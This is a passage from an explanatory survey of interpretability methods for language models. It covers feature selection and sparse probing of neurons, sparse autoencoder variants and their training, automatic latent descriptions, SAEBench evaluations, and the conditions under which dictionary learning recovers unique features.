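Whether duplicate units are a problem also depends on the researcher's purpose. Kohavi and John call a variable strongly relevant if removing it alone would make the best possible classifier worse. A variable is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adding it to some subset of the other variables would improve the best classifier for that subset. Each of two exact copies is at most weakly relevant, because the other can always replace it. A researcher who only wants a good classifier can drop either copy, but one who wants to know where a network represents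 French needs both, and may be misled if switching off one has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a search for the smallest set of neurons can miss important ones because of this redundancy. They suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again.

### Wrappers and their cost

A wrapper can handle both kinds of pair because it measures how well variables work together. In Kohavi and John's procedure, the researcher sets aside a test set and divides the remaining data into five parts. For each candidate subset of variables, the researcher trains the classifier on four parts and measures its accuracy on the fifth, repeating this so that each part is held out once. The subset's score is the average accuracy minus a penalty of 0.1 percentage points per variable. The search starts with no variables, adds or removes one at a time, and stops when no single change improves the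 score.

The researcher has to report accuracy on the separate test set. Kohavi and John note that some earlier researchers reported the accuracy measured during the search, which is too optimistic because the search chose the subset that does best on those data.

Kohavi and John's results show both the value of wrappers and the limits of adding variables one at a time. On eight real datasets, selection raised the average accuracy of ID3, a program that learns decision trees, from 84.5% to 86.7%. On six artificial datasets, most of which involve interactions between variables, it lowered the average from 86.1% to 76.5%. In one of these, the label is "(A₀ and A₁) or (B₀ and B₁)", and another variable agrees with the label 75% of the time. The search picks that variable first. No single addition then improves accuracy, so the search stops at 75%, whereas ID3 with all the variables reached 100%.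 Best-first search, which can return to subsets it passed over earlier, worked much better.

Testing larger groups of neurons would avoid this problem, but a language model has too many neurons to test every group. Pythia 6.9B, an open model, has 16,384 neurons in each layer. They form about 134 million pairs, and a wrapper has to train a probe for each pair. Choosing five neurons one at a time takes only about 82,000 fits, because each of the five steps tests every remaining neuron once. If one fit took a hundredth of a second, testing all the pairs would take more than 15 days, while the one-at-a-time search would take about 14 minutes.

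Those times are for one concept in one layer. For 100 concepts and all 32 layers, the one-at-a-time search would take a month, or five months with five-fold cross-validation. Guyon and Elisseeff defend wrappers against the criticism that they are brute force, and point out that a coarse search can even reduce overfitting. Still, the long running time helps to explain why wrappers are rare in this field.

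One could also start with all the neurons and remove them one at a time. This makes it easier to keep neurons that are only useful together, since removing either one would visibly hurt the classifier's performance. But going from 16,384 neurons down to five requires fitting about 134 million classifiers, most of them on thousands of neurons.

### Embedded methods

Embedded methods save most of this work by using the weights of a classifier trained on all the variables. In recursive feature elimination, the researcher trains a linear classifier, removes the variable whose weight is closest to zero, and trains again on the rest. Each step takes one fit, whereas a wrapper would need one for every remaining variable. Removing several variables at once is faster still. Discarding half of them at each step would take 15 fits to go from 16,384 neurons to one.

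Retraining matters because a variable's weight depends on which others are present. Suppose two identical neurons should have a combined weight of 1, and an unrelated neuron should have a weight of 0.7. Many classifiers penalise the sum of squared weights, so they give each copy 0.5. A ranking based on this single fit would put the unrelated neuron first. Recursive elimination removes one copy and retrains, and the remaining copy then gets the full weight of 1. The weights are comparable only if the researcher first puts the variables on the same scale.

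The lasso does the selection within a single fit. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, was looking for a compromise between two older methods. Choosing the best subset gives a model that people can interpret, but small changes in the data can lead to a very different subset. Ridge regression, which limits the sum of squared weights, is more stable but keeps every variable. The lasso instead limits the sum of the absolute weights. Given inputs xᵢⱼ and targets yᵢ, it chooses a constant α and weights βⱼ that minimise

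Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)², subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t.

The researcher sets t, usually by cross-validation. A small t forces some weights to be exactly zero, and the variables with non-zero weights are the selected ones.

In one of Tibshirani's examples, y = 6x₁ + 3x₂ with no noise, and both variables have the same scale. Without a limit, the weights are 6 and 3, which add up to 9. If the limit t is 6, the lasso reduces both weights by the same amount, to 4.5 and 1.5. If t is 3, they become 3 and 0, so the second variable drops out. Ridge regression on uncorrelated variables would divide both weights by the same number, and neither would reach zero.

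When there are many uncorrelated variables, the same rule applies to each. If b is the weight that ordinary least squares would give, the lasso's weight is

sign(b) × max(|b| − γ, 0),

where γ depends on t. Weights smaller than γ disappear and all the others shrink by γ. The method also works when there are more variables than examples, which is the usual situation with neurons. It is closely related to the method from compressed sensing that looks for feature strengths with the smallest absolute sum.

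Duplicate neurons remain a problem for the lasso. If two neurons are identical, weights of 1 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and have the same absolute sum, so both solutions score equally well. If the neurons are nearly identical, small differences in the sample may determine which one the lasso selects, so the selection does not show that the network uses one and not the other.

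### Sparse probing of neurons

Gurnee and colleagues combined these methods in 2023 to study neurons in language models. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 concepts. These included nine natural languages, nine programming languages, parts of speech, compound words, LaTeX formatting, and facts about people such as their occupation. For each concept, they trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that use at most a fixed number of neurons, and tested them on held-out data.

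To save time, they began every experiment by keeping only the layer's 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference. They then compared several methods of choosing a few neurons from these. For each method, they trained a new probe on the chosen neurons.

Three of the methods were filters, based on mean difference, the F-statistic and mutual information. A fourth, an embedded method, trained a probe on all the candidates with the lasso's ℓ1 penalty and ranked the neurons by the size of their weights. The researchers also proposed two methods. One of these, adaptive thresholding, is a form of recursive elimination that repeatedly trains a probe and keeps the neurons with the largest weights, leaving fewer neurons each time.

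Optimal sparse probing looks for the best group of neurons of a given size and can prove that no other group would do better. It is also an embedded method, because it optimises the classifier under a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights. If probes on the neurons ranked highest by some score perform badly, the layer may lack the information or the score may have picked the wrong neurons. Finding the provably best group rules out the second explanation, but only for the training data and the candidate neurons. Because the method is slow, the researchers gave it only 50 candidates, which already form 537 million groups of eight, and stopped it after a minute.

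They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe finds). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The results below are averages over models and concepts, using the best layer for each, without adaptive thresholding.

| Method | Type | 1 neuron | 3 neurons | 5 neurons | 8 neurons | Seconds |
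|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | Filter | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | Filter | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | Filter | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| ℓ1 weights | Embedded | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | Embedded | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

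The choice of method makes little difference. Mean difference ignores duplicates and interactions, but it is always within 0.016 of the best method and is about 180 times faster than optimal sparse probing. The embedded methods do slightly better with several neurons, as one would expect if the filters choose some redundant neurons. With a single neuron, ℓ1 weights do worst, probably because the largest weight in a joint fit need not belong to the best individual neuron.

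The comparison somewhat favours mean difference, because it had already been used to filter the candidates for every other method. A neuron like the citation detector in the Korean example would rarely have passed that filter. The filtering may also help explain why random neurons did so well. All the scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same scores they report.

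Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean difference for experiments that must be very fast or very large, and adaptive thresholding for comparing many group sizes when there is more time. They recommend optimal sparse probing for researchers who need a guarantee of optimality and have enough compute. They also suggest combining the methods, using a fast filter to find promising layers and neurons and then an optimal method to refine and check the result.

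Selecting among neurons only makes sense if individual neurons are special in some way. A test on compound words in the early layers of Pythia 1B compared the 50 best neurons with the 50 best from a set of random combinations of neurons, and the individual neurons were better predictors. This is consistent with neurons forming a privileged basis, although most neurons in these layers were polysemantic.

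The researchers also used true and false completions of factual statements to test whether the models represent falsehood. Probes using small groups of neurons performed poorly, and accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, when it reached 90% in the best layer. They suspect that even this probe detected how unexpected a completion was rather than whether it was false. A concept may therefore have no small group of neurons dedicated to it, even though a direction that combines many neurons can predict the label.

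Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, but the pattern varied. Some concepts, such as parts of speech, were represented in much the same way in models of all sizes. For others, a larger model may replace one broad neuron with several narrow ones. For example, text in capital letters might be an abbreviation, a Python constant or someone shouting online. If a large model has a separate neuron for each, a researcher who labels only "all capitals" will need more neurons to predict the label.

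### Choosing the examples

With thousands of labelled texts, a chance correlation is less of a danger than a neuron that tracks something else that accompanies the concept in the dataset. Collecting more examples of the same kind will not fix the latter problem. Gurnee and colleagues had 6,000 examples for each set of occupations, so the best of 16,384 irrelevant neurons would typically reach a correlation of only about 0.06 with a label. Researchers can check for chance results more directly by using random labels or decoy variables.

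In the earlier example of the probe for politicians, suppose a layer has three ideal neurons. One responds only to the names of politicians, one to all political content and one to the names of all people. A researcher looking for the politician neuron collects names of politicians and an equal number of negative examples. The F1 scores of the three neurons depend on which negative examples the researcher chooses.

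| Negative examples | Politician neuron | Politics neuron | Person neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Names of other people | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Political phrases without names | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Half names, half political phrases | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the mixed set identifies the right neuron. Testing on held-out data does not reveal the problem with the other sets, because the held-out examples have the same flaw. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as a tension in how to choose negative examples, and advise separating the concept as far as possible from everything correlated with it.

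Their own dataset only partly does this. It contains the names of politicians, actors, athletes, journalists, researchers and singers, each with the preceding text, and the negative examples for "politician" are people with the other five occupations. These examples would rule out a neuron that responds to people in general, but they might not rule out one that responds to politics, especially since the text before a politician's name is often about politics.

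Such correlates did affect the researchers' results. Some neurons seemed to respond to the names of athletes in a particular sport, such as baseball. When the researchers looked at average activations for every token in the vocabulary, they found that most of these neurons responded to anything connected with the sport, and that the ice hockey neuron appeared to be a neuron for Canada.

The problem was even clearer with compound words. For "social security", the negative examples were phrases that contained "social" or "security" but not both. Many individual neurons separated compound words from such phrases almost perfectly, but on a much larger collection of text they also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases that were not in the dataset. Looking only at the 20 texts that activate a neuron most strongly would not have revealed this either.

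A random sample of negative examples can also contain too few of a rare kind to show that a neuron responds to it. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 score above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers. But in the full data, titles accounted for fewer than half of the tokens that activated it, and the rest were section headings. Headings make up such a small share of non-title text that such a sample contains very few of them.

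A small set of variables can also predict labels for the wrong reason. Kohavi and John describe an algorithm that searches for the smallest set of variables that determines every training label. If medical records include social security numbers, the algorithm selects only that number, because no two patients share it, and the classifier is useless for new patients. Gurnee and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by allowing each name to appear at most three times in a dataset, so that neurons for a few famous people would not dominate.

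Some concepts belong to a whole passage rather than a single token. To find neurons for French, the researchers averaged each neuron's activation over the passage. Averaging can make a neuron for French nouns look like a neuron for French, so they then recorded the neuron's activation on every token. All the passages came from European Parliament proceedings, which are similar in topic and style, and the researchers accept that a probe might pick up topic or style instead of language.

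Precision and recall can help diagnose a mismatch between a neuron and a concept. High recall with low precision means the neuron responds to the concept and to other things, so it may represent something broader or be polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests it represents something narrower. Using the label "verb", researchers found a neuron with high precision but low recall that fired on most verbs but not on passive ones.

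A probe that needs several neurons is also ambiguous, because the concept may be in superposition or may be a combination of simpler ones. The researchers found neurons for a person's sex and for whether the person is alive. Together with a neuron for football, these could identify living female footballers, even if the model has no separate feature for them. If the concept is a union, such as "athlete" as a union of several sports, researchers can check whether only one of the neurons is active for each person. That check does not work when all the parts are active at once.

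### Concepts that nobody labels

Labelled selection can only find concepts that someone has thought to label. Precision and recall can show that a neuron doesn't match the label, but someone still has to guess what it does match.

Gurnee and colleagues accept this and see labelled selection as a complement to unlabelled methods. They propose building a large library of labelled datasets, perhaps with help from AI, for concepts that matter to safety, fairness and high-stakes decisions. Researchers could use it to examine each new model and to test whether an unlabelled method has found the concepts it should. They point out that larger models may represent more specific concepts, so datasets that suit small models may be too coarse for them.

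The researchers reply to the objection that probes only show correlations by saying that a probe is where an investigation starts. They followed up their case studies with other evidence, such as which output words a neuron makes more likely and what happens when they set it to zero. Setting a single French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the prediction error on French text by 8% and barely affected other languages. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, the increase was only 0.2%. Ablating individual neurons that predicted people's sex, occupation or whether they were alive had very little effect on the model's answers about those facts. The researchers suggest that the model may work out the fact earlier and these neurons only respond to it, or that other neurons carry the same information.

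## Learning a dictionary of features without labels

Researchers who don't know which concepts to label can learn a dictionary of features instead. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that dictionaries are most useful in this situation. They accept that simpler methods may be better at detecting a concept the researcher already knows, such as whether a text mentions dogs. But a researcher who wants to find out which concepts predict that people will click on a headline would have to guess those concepts before using labelled selection.

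Dictionaries can find concepts that few people would think to test. Peng, Movva and colleagues list one latent for people named Katie or Kathryn and another for complaints that Congress has done nothing, both learned from congressional speeches. A third, learned from a language model, responds to the idea that everything is bigger in Texas. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model that answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their strength on that one response and found one for Chinese text.

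Dictionary learning can also use far more data, because nobody has to label it. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) describes a procedure that extracts concepts from an image model and then looks for names for them. Researchers can use the same dictionary for many questions, whereas a labelled dataset covers only the concepts that were labelled.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

The method comes from research on vision. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a dictionary that could build any small patch of a natural photograph from a few atoms. Let x be the patch, D the matrix whose columns are the atoms, and z the list of coefficients. They minimised

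‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (a penalty on non-zero coefficients),

where λ sets the importance of sparsity. They alternated between finding the best coefficients for each patch and adjusting the atoms. The resulting atoms looked like short edges at particular positions and angles, much like the patterns that some neurons in the visual cortex respond to. Nobody had labelled any edges.

K-SVD, which Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein published in 2006, allows each example at most k atoms and updates the atoms one at a time. To update an atom, K-SVD takes the examples that use that atom, subtracts the other atoms' contributions, and finds the direction that best fits what is left. A standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition (SVD), gives this direction and the new coefficients. The method generalises k-means clustering, in which each example uses exactly one atom, with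 a coefficient of 1.

Both methods search for the best coefficients for every example, which is slow for hundreds of millions of activations. A sparse autoencoder instead uses an encoder to compute all the coefficients in a single pass, though less accurately. Researchers trained such networks on images in the early 2010s and again found edges. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) combines the two approaches in an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an older technique that chooses one atom at a time and subtracts its contribution before choosing the next.

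### One activation, step by step

In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),

x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where x is the activation, z holds the strengths of the m latents, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The columns of W_dec are the atoms. The bias b shifts the activations so that typical ones are near zero, and c raises or lowers each latent's response. In the Gemma example, with 2,304 dimensions and 73,728 latents, each of the two matrices contains about 170 million numbers. Training adjusts all of them to minimise the loss

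‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The sum is the ℓ1 penalty, which is the same as the sum of absolute values because ReLU leaves no negative strengths.

The three arrows for French, tennis and questions can be a small dictionary. Suppose the encoder's weights equal the atoms, both biases are zero and λ is 0.1. A French text about tennis has the activation (0.5, 0.87).

| Step | Calculation | Result |
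|---|---|---|
| Encode | Dot product with each arrow | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| Apply ReLU | Replace negative values with zero | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| Decode | 0.5 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.25, 0.43) |
| Measure the error | Squared length of (0.5, 0.87) − (0.25, 0.43) | 0.25 |
| Add the penalty | 0.25 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5) | 0.35 |

Training then changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss. Each active atom moves towards the part of the activation that the reconstruction missed, here (0.25, 0.43), and the question atom does not move because its strength was zero. Strengths of 1, 1 and 0 would reconstruct the activation exactly and reduce the loss to 0.2. However, no setting of this encoder gives the correct strengths for each concept alone and every pair of concepts.

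The atoms also need a fixed length. Otherwise, training could double the length of every atom and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) rescales each atom to length 1 after every update.

### Ways of enforcing sparsity

ReLU alone doesn't make the strengths sparse enough, because it keeps small positive values. The ℓ1 penalty removes these, just as the lasso removes small weights. If the active atoms are at right angles to one another, the penalty sets strengths below λ/2 to zero and reduces the others by λ/2.

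Other types of autoencoder choose the active latents differently. The table applies each type's rule to two tokens and four latents. The ℓ1 penalty uses λ = 0.8. TopK keeps two latents per token, BatchTopK keeps an average of two per token, and JumpReLU uses thresholds of 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 for the four latents.

| Rule | Token with many concepts | Token with few concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 4, 3, 0.3 | 2, 0.6, 0.2, −1 |
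| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 4.6, 3.6, 2.6, 0 | 1.6, 0.2, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 5, 4, 0, 0 | 2, 0.6, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 2, 0.6, 0, 0 |

The ℓ1 penalty makes the latents' activations too weak, and raising λ so that fewer latents are active weakens them further. The researcher also has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. Shu and colleagues describe Gated autoencoders, which calculate which latents are active separately from how strong their activations are, and apply the penalty only to the first calculation. This avoids weakening the activations but requires extra parameters and another term in the loss.

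TopK keeps the k largest values and needs no penalty, so its loss is just the reconstruction error. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU autoencoders at the same sparsity and about as well as Gated ones. The researcher can also set k directly. But every token gets the same number of latents, so in the table TopK discards a strength of 3 on one token and keeps a strength of 0.6 on the other.

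BatchTopK keeps the B × k largest latent values across a batch of B tokens, rather than k for each token, so some tokens get more than k latents and others get fewer. During training, however, the latents that stay active on a token depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces this rule with a fixed threshold that gives the same average sparsity.

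JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent. It sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged, so there is no shrinkage. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of adding up their strengths. This makes training harder, because a tiny change to a threshold usually doesn't change the count, which leaves no gradient for adjusting the threshold. Researchers instead use an approximate derivative based on values very close to the threshold.

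McDougall and colleagues consider JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives. They penalise the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, which makes the sparsity easier to control. They also penalise latents that are active very often, and an aggressive version of this penalty eliminated all latents active on more than 10% of tokens.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* that different sparse autoencoders implicitly assume different things about how concepts are distributed. TopK, for example, best suits data in which every token has about the same number of active features.

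All these rules have difficulty with a broad concept that includes a narrower one. Suppose "female name" has the direction (1, 0) and the name "Lily" adds (0, 1), so the activation on "Lily" is (1, 1). A dictionary with these two atoms needs both to represent the activation, but a dictionary with an atom along (1, 1) needs only that one. Sparsity therefore favours a latent for "Lily" that includes the broad concept, while the latent for female names does not activate on "Lily". Researchers call this feature absorption. Bussmann and colleagues found it in a small model trained on children's stories. One latent in a dictionary of 300 responded to words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily", but the corresponding latent in a dictionary of 1,000 no longer responded to "Lily".

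Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to keep a broad latent active on inputs that a narrower latent also covers. The researcher puts the latents in order and chooses several sizes, m₁ < m₂ < … < m. The loss is the sum of the reconstruction errors from using only the first m₁ latents, only the first m₂, and so on up to all m. If the first m₁ latents include "female name" but not "Lily", the "female name" latent has to be active on "Lily", or the first m₁ latents will reconstruct the activation badly.

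In a test with artificial features arranged in a tree, a standard autoencoder's latents for broad features stopped responding when narrower features were present, while a Matryoshka autoencoder's stayed active. The Matryoshka autoencoder takes somewhat longer to train and has a slightly larger reconstruction error. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that different training runs or sparsity levels will produce the same features.

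### Dead latents and the choice of size

Training only moves the atoms of active latents, so a latent that no longer activates on any token is unlikely to recover. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not been active in 10 million tokens. Without precautions, up to 90% of their latents died. This count may include some latents that are rarely active rather than dead, since a latent for a concept that occurs at random, on average once in 10 million tokens, would be inactive for a stretch of that length 37% of the time.

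To reduce the number of dead latents, they initialized each latent's encoder weights to its atom and added a loss term that uses dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed. This term moves the dead latents towards parts of the activations that the dictionary doesn't yet cover. In their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

The researcher still has to choose the dictionary size m and the sparsity level k without knowing how many features the network has. Increasing either one reduces the reconstruction error. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports on two published dictionaries for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 16,000 latents. The dictionary that averages 38 active latents leaves 22.6% of the variance unexplained, and the one that averages 76 leaves 18.6%.

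Gao and colleagues found that the error falls steadily as the dictionary grows but approaches a limit above zero. The limit is lower when k is larger. Larger language models need more latents to reach the same error. A dictionary with ten times as many latents needs roughly four times as many training tokens.

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error without being informative. An enormous dictionary with an atom for every possible direction could reconstruct any activation from one latent without revealing any structure. Larger dictionaries can also be worse in practice. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested dictionaries for Qwen3 models by replacing activations with their reconstructions. For attention layers, dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved the model's performance less reliably than those with 16,000.

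Researchers often train dictionaries of several sizes and let users choose. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries for four layers of each model they studied, with about 16,000 to one million latents and targets of 10, 50 or 150 active latents. The Qwen Team mostly used 16 times as many latents as dimensions, with k set to 50 or 100.

### Dictionaries for large models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries from a one-layer language model. The next year, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only 12 million were alive. In a smaller dictionary for the same model, they found a latent for "sycophantic praise". Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations.

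"Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders" shows that the same dictionary can look much better on one measure than on another. Replacing GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions made its predictions about as good as those of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. On a common alternative measure, which compares the reconstruction with setting the whole activation to zero, the dictionary scored 98.2%. The paper describes this measure as misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good.

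Training dictionaries for every layer of a model is expensive, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) saw as a barrier to research outside industry. They released Gemma Scope, a collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models. It contains more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million latents in total, many of which probably overlap (Google DeepMind, 2024).

Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training to fit JumpReLU dictionaries to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They also released transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input. For the models that Google had tuned to follow instructions, the collection includes versions fine-tuned on those models' own replies to users.

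In 2026, the Qwen Team released dictionaries for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. He et al. trained other dictionaries for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models and promised in June 2026 to release them within months.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* evaluates 44 dictionaries from both Gemma Scope releases, a similar collection for Llama models, and OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) uses Gemma Scope 2. *DLM-Scope* extends TopK autoencoders to diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly one token after another.

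### How dictionary learning differs from classical selection

Classical selection and dictionary learning both use sparsity, but they apply it to different problems.

| | Selection with labels | Dictionary learning |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate variables | Existing columns, such as neurons | Atoms learned from the data |
| Target | A label | The activation itself |
| Sparsity | One small set of variables for all texts | A different small set for each token |
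| Typical data | Hundreds or thousands of labelled texts | Hundreds of millions of tokens or more |
| Meaning of the result | Stated in advance | Worked out afterwards |
| Basic check on new data | Accuracy | Reconstruction error |

Dictionary learning is most closely parallel to the lasso. If the dictionary is fixed, finding the strengths for one activation with an ℓ1 penalty is a lasso problem, with the activation's coordinates as the examples and the atoms as the variables. In the Gemma example, each token would need its own regression with 2,304 rows and 73,728 columns. Unlike an ordinary lasso, which selects one set of variables for the whole dataset from fixed columns, dictionary learning selects a set for each activation and changes the columns throughout training. The encoder only approximates the solution to each regression.

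Training for reconstruction favours atoms that account for much of the variation in the activations. A concept that hardly affects the activation may get no atom, even if it matters for the network's output. McDougall and colleagues addressed this for a few dictionaries by adding a short final stage of training, in which the loss also measured how much the reconstruction changed the network's predictions.

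Learning the dictionary doesn't identify which latent represents a particular concept, so researchers usually select latents using labelled examples. According to the Qwen Team, the common method is the mean-difference filter, applied to latents instead of neurons.

Other methods vary the score or the number of latents. For each of 61 classification tasks, Gao and colleagues trained a separate probe on every latent and kept the best one. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a test, run on 113 tasks, that selects one, two or five latents and trains a probe on them with an ℓ1 penalty. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues score latents by how specific they are to one language.

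This labelled step brings back the problem of chance correlations. It can be worse than with neurons, because a dictionary usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons. Some searches also use very few examples. To find candidate latents for refusal, He and colleagues looked for those active most often and most strongly in a reply refusing to help with hacking. Such a search could also pick out latents for apologies or computer security.

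### Automatic descriptions

A dictionary with millions of latents is too large for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. In 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a procedure in which researchers collect texts that activate a latent, mark the tokens where it is active, and prompt a language model to describe what they have in common. The group estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

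Descriptions based only on the texts that activate a latent most strongly were too narrow, while those based on texts sampled from the whole range of activation strengths also fitted weaker activations.

Researchers test a latent's description by having a language model use the description to predict when the latent will be active. EleutherAI compared several ways of doing this.

| Test | The language model's task |
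|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the latent's strength on every token |
| Detection | Identify the texts on which the latent is active |
| Fuzzing | Identify the texts in which the correct tokens are marked |
| Generation | Write new texts that activate the latent |

The detection test gives the model 50 texts that activate the latent, five from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, and 20 random texts that don't. Detection and fuzzing cost far less than simulation, and their average score correlates with the simulation score at 0.61.

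A description can get a near-perfect score even when it is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word 'stop'", the language model will correctly classify all 50 activating texts, and probably the 20 random texts too, because few of those contain the word. Generation is a harder test, and many descriptions failed it because the texts generated from them did not activate the latent.

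Some latents are easier to interpret from their effect on the model's output than from the texts that activate them. One latent in a small Pythia model was active on an apparently random mixture of function words and punctuation, but it clearly made words such as "she" and "her" more likely. A method that uses only activating texts would miss this effect.

### What SAEBench measures

McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to measure the quality of a sparse autoencoder. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses eight tests.

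| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the network predicts the next token from reconstructed activations |
| Automated interpretability | How well automatic descriptions predict when latents are active |
| Sparse probing | How well a few latents predict a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How often latents for a word's first letter miss words that begin with it |
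| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing latents for one concept stops a classifier from relying on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing latents for one concept affects only the probe for that concept |
| RAVEL | Whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, but not others, such as its language |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but preserves other knowledge |

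In one version of the spurious correlation test, the researchers train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses on data in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the classifier learns to rely partly on gender. They then remove the latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. If its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained on balanced data reaches 90%, the dictionary scores 0.5 because removing the latents closed half the gap.

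Most of the tests in SAEBench depend on concepts that someone has labelled. The absorption test even treats the direction of a probe trained on labelled data as the true direction of the feature. SAEBench can therefore show whether a dictionary contains concepts that people expect, but it is much less useful for checking whether the unexpected ones are real.

The researchers compared seven types of autoencoder on one layer each of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, using three dictionary sizes and six sparsity levels. At typical sparsity levels, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on absorption, spurious correlation removal, targeted probe perturbation and RAVEL, and were close to the best on sparse probing. They were slightly worse at reconstruction. Their advantage was clearest with 65,000 latents and small or absent in smaller dictionaries.

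TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Gated autoencoders often performed similarly, even though their designers mainly aimed to improve reconstruction. Except in Matryoshka autoencoders, larger dictionaries did worse on absorption and spurious correlation removal.

ReLU autoencoders at first seemed to show less absorption than other types, but after the researchers improved their training, they showed the most. The researchers think the first result looked better than it should have because many of the original latents were dead.

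The researchers also trained dictionaries on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights. These scored much lower than dictionaries for the trained model on every test except targeted probe perturbation. They advise caution in comparing the two, because they designed most of the tests to compare dictionaries for the same network.

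## The case that a model has one set of features to recover

A dictionary's atoms may not be the directions the network uses, even if the dictionary reconstructs activations well and contains many familiar concepts. Peng and colleagues argue that a network has a definite set of features, which they call atomic, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them. Their argument starts from a mathematical result. If every activation is a sum of a few directions, then under certain conditions only one dictionary can describe those activations.

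### Why sparsity can single out a dictionary

Without a sparsity constraint, many dictionaries fit equally well. Any two non-parallel vectors in a plane can be combined to reach every point in it, so the points don't reveal which two vectors produced them. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie along a few lines through the origin, and a dictionary that uses one atom per activation needs an atom along each line. If two features can be active together, the activations lie on planes. In a space of three or more dimensions, the plane spanned by the features for French and tennis can meet the plane spanned by those for French and questions in a single line, which is the direction for French.

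In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved that this idea works for any number k of active features. They assume that no two combinations of at most k features produce the same activation (the spark condition) and that the data include enough varied examples of every group of k features. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces every example exactly, using at most k atoms for each, is then the original, except that its atoms may have a different order and scale. The inventors of K-SVD published a similar theorem in 2006, but it required the competing dictionary to satisfy the spark condition too. Hillar and Sommer dropped that assumption, so their result holds whichever algorithm found the competing dictionary.

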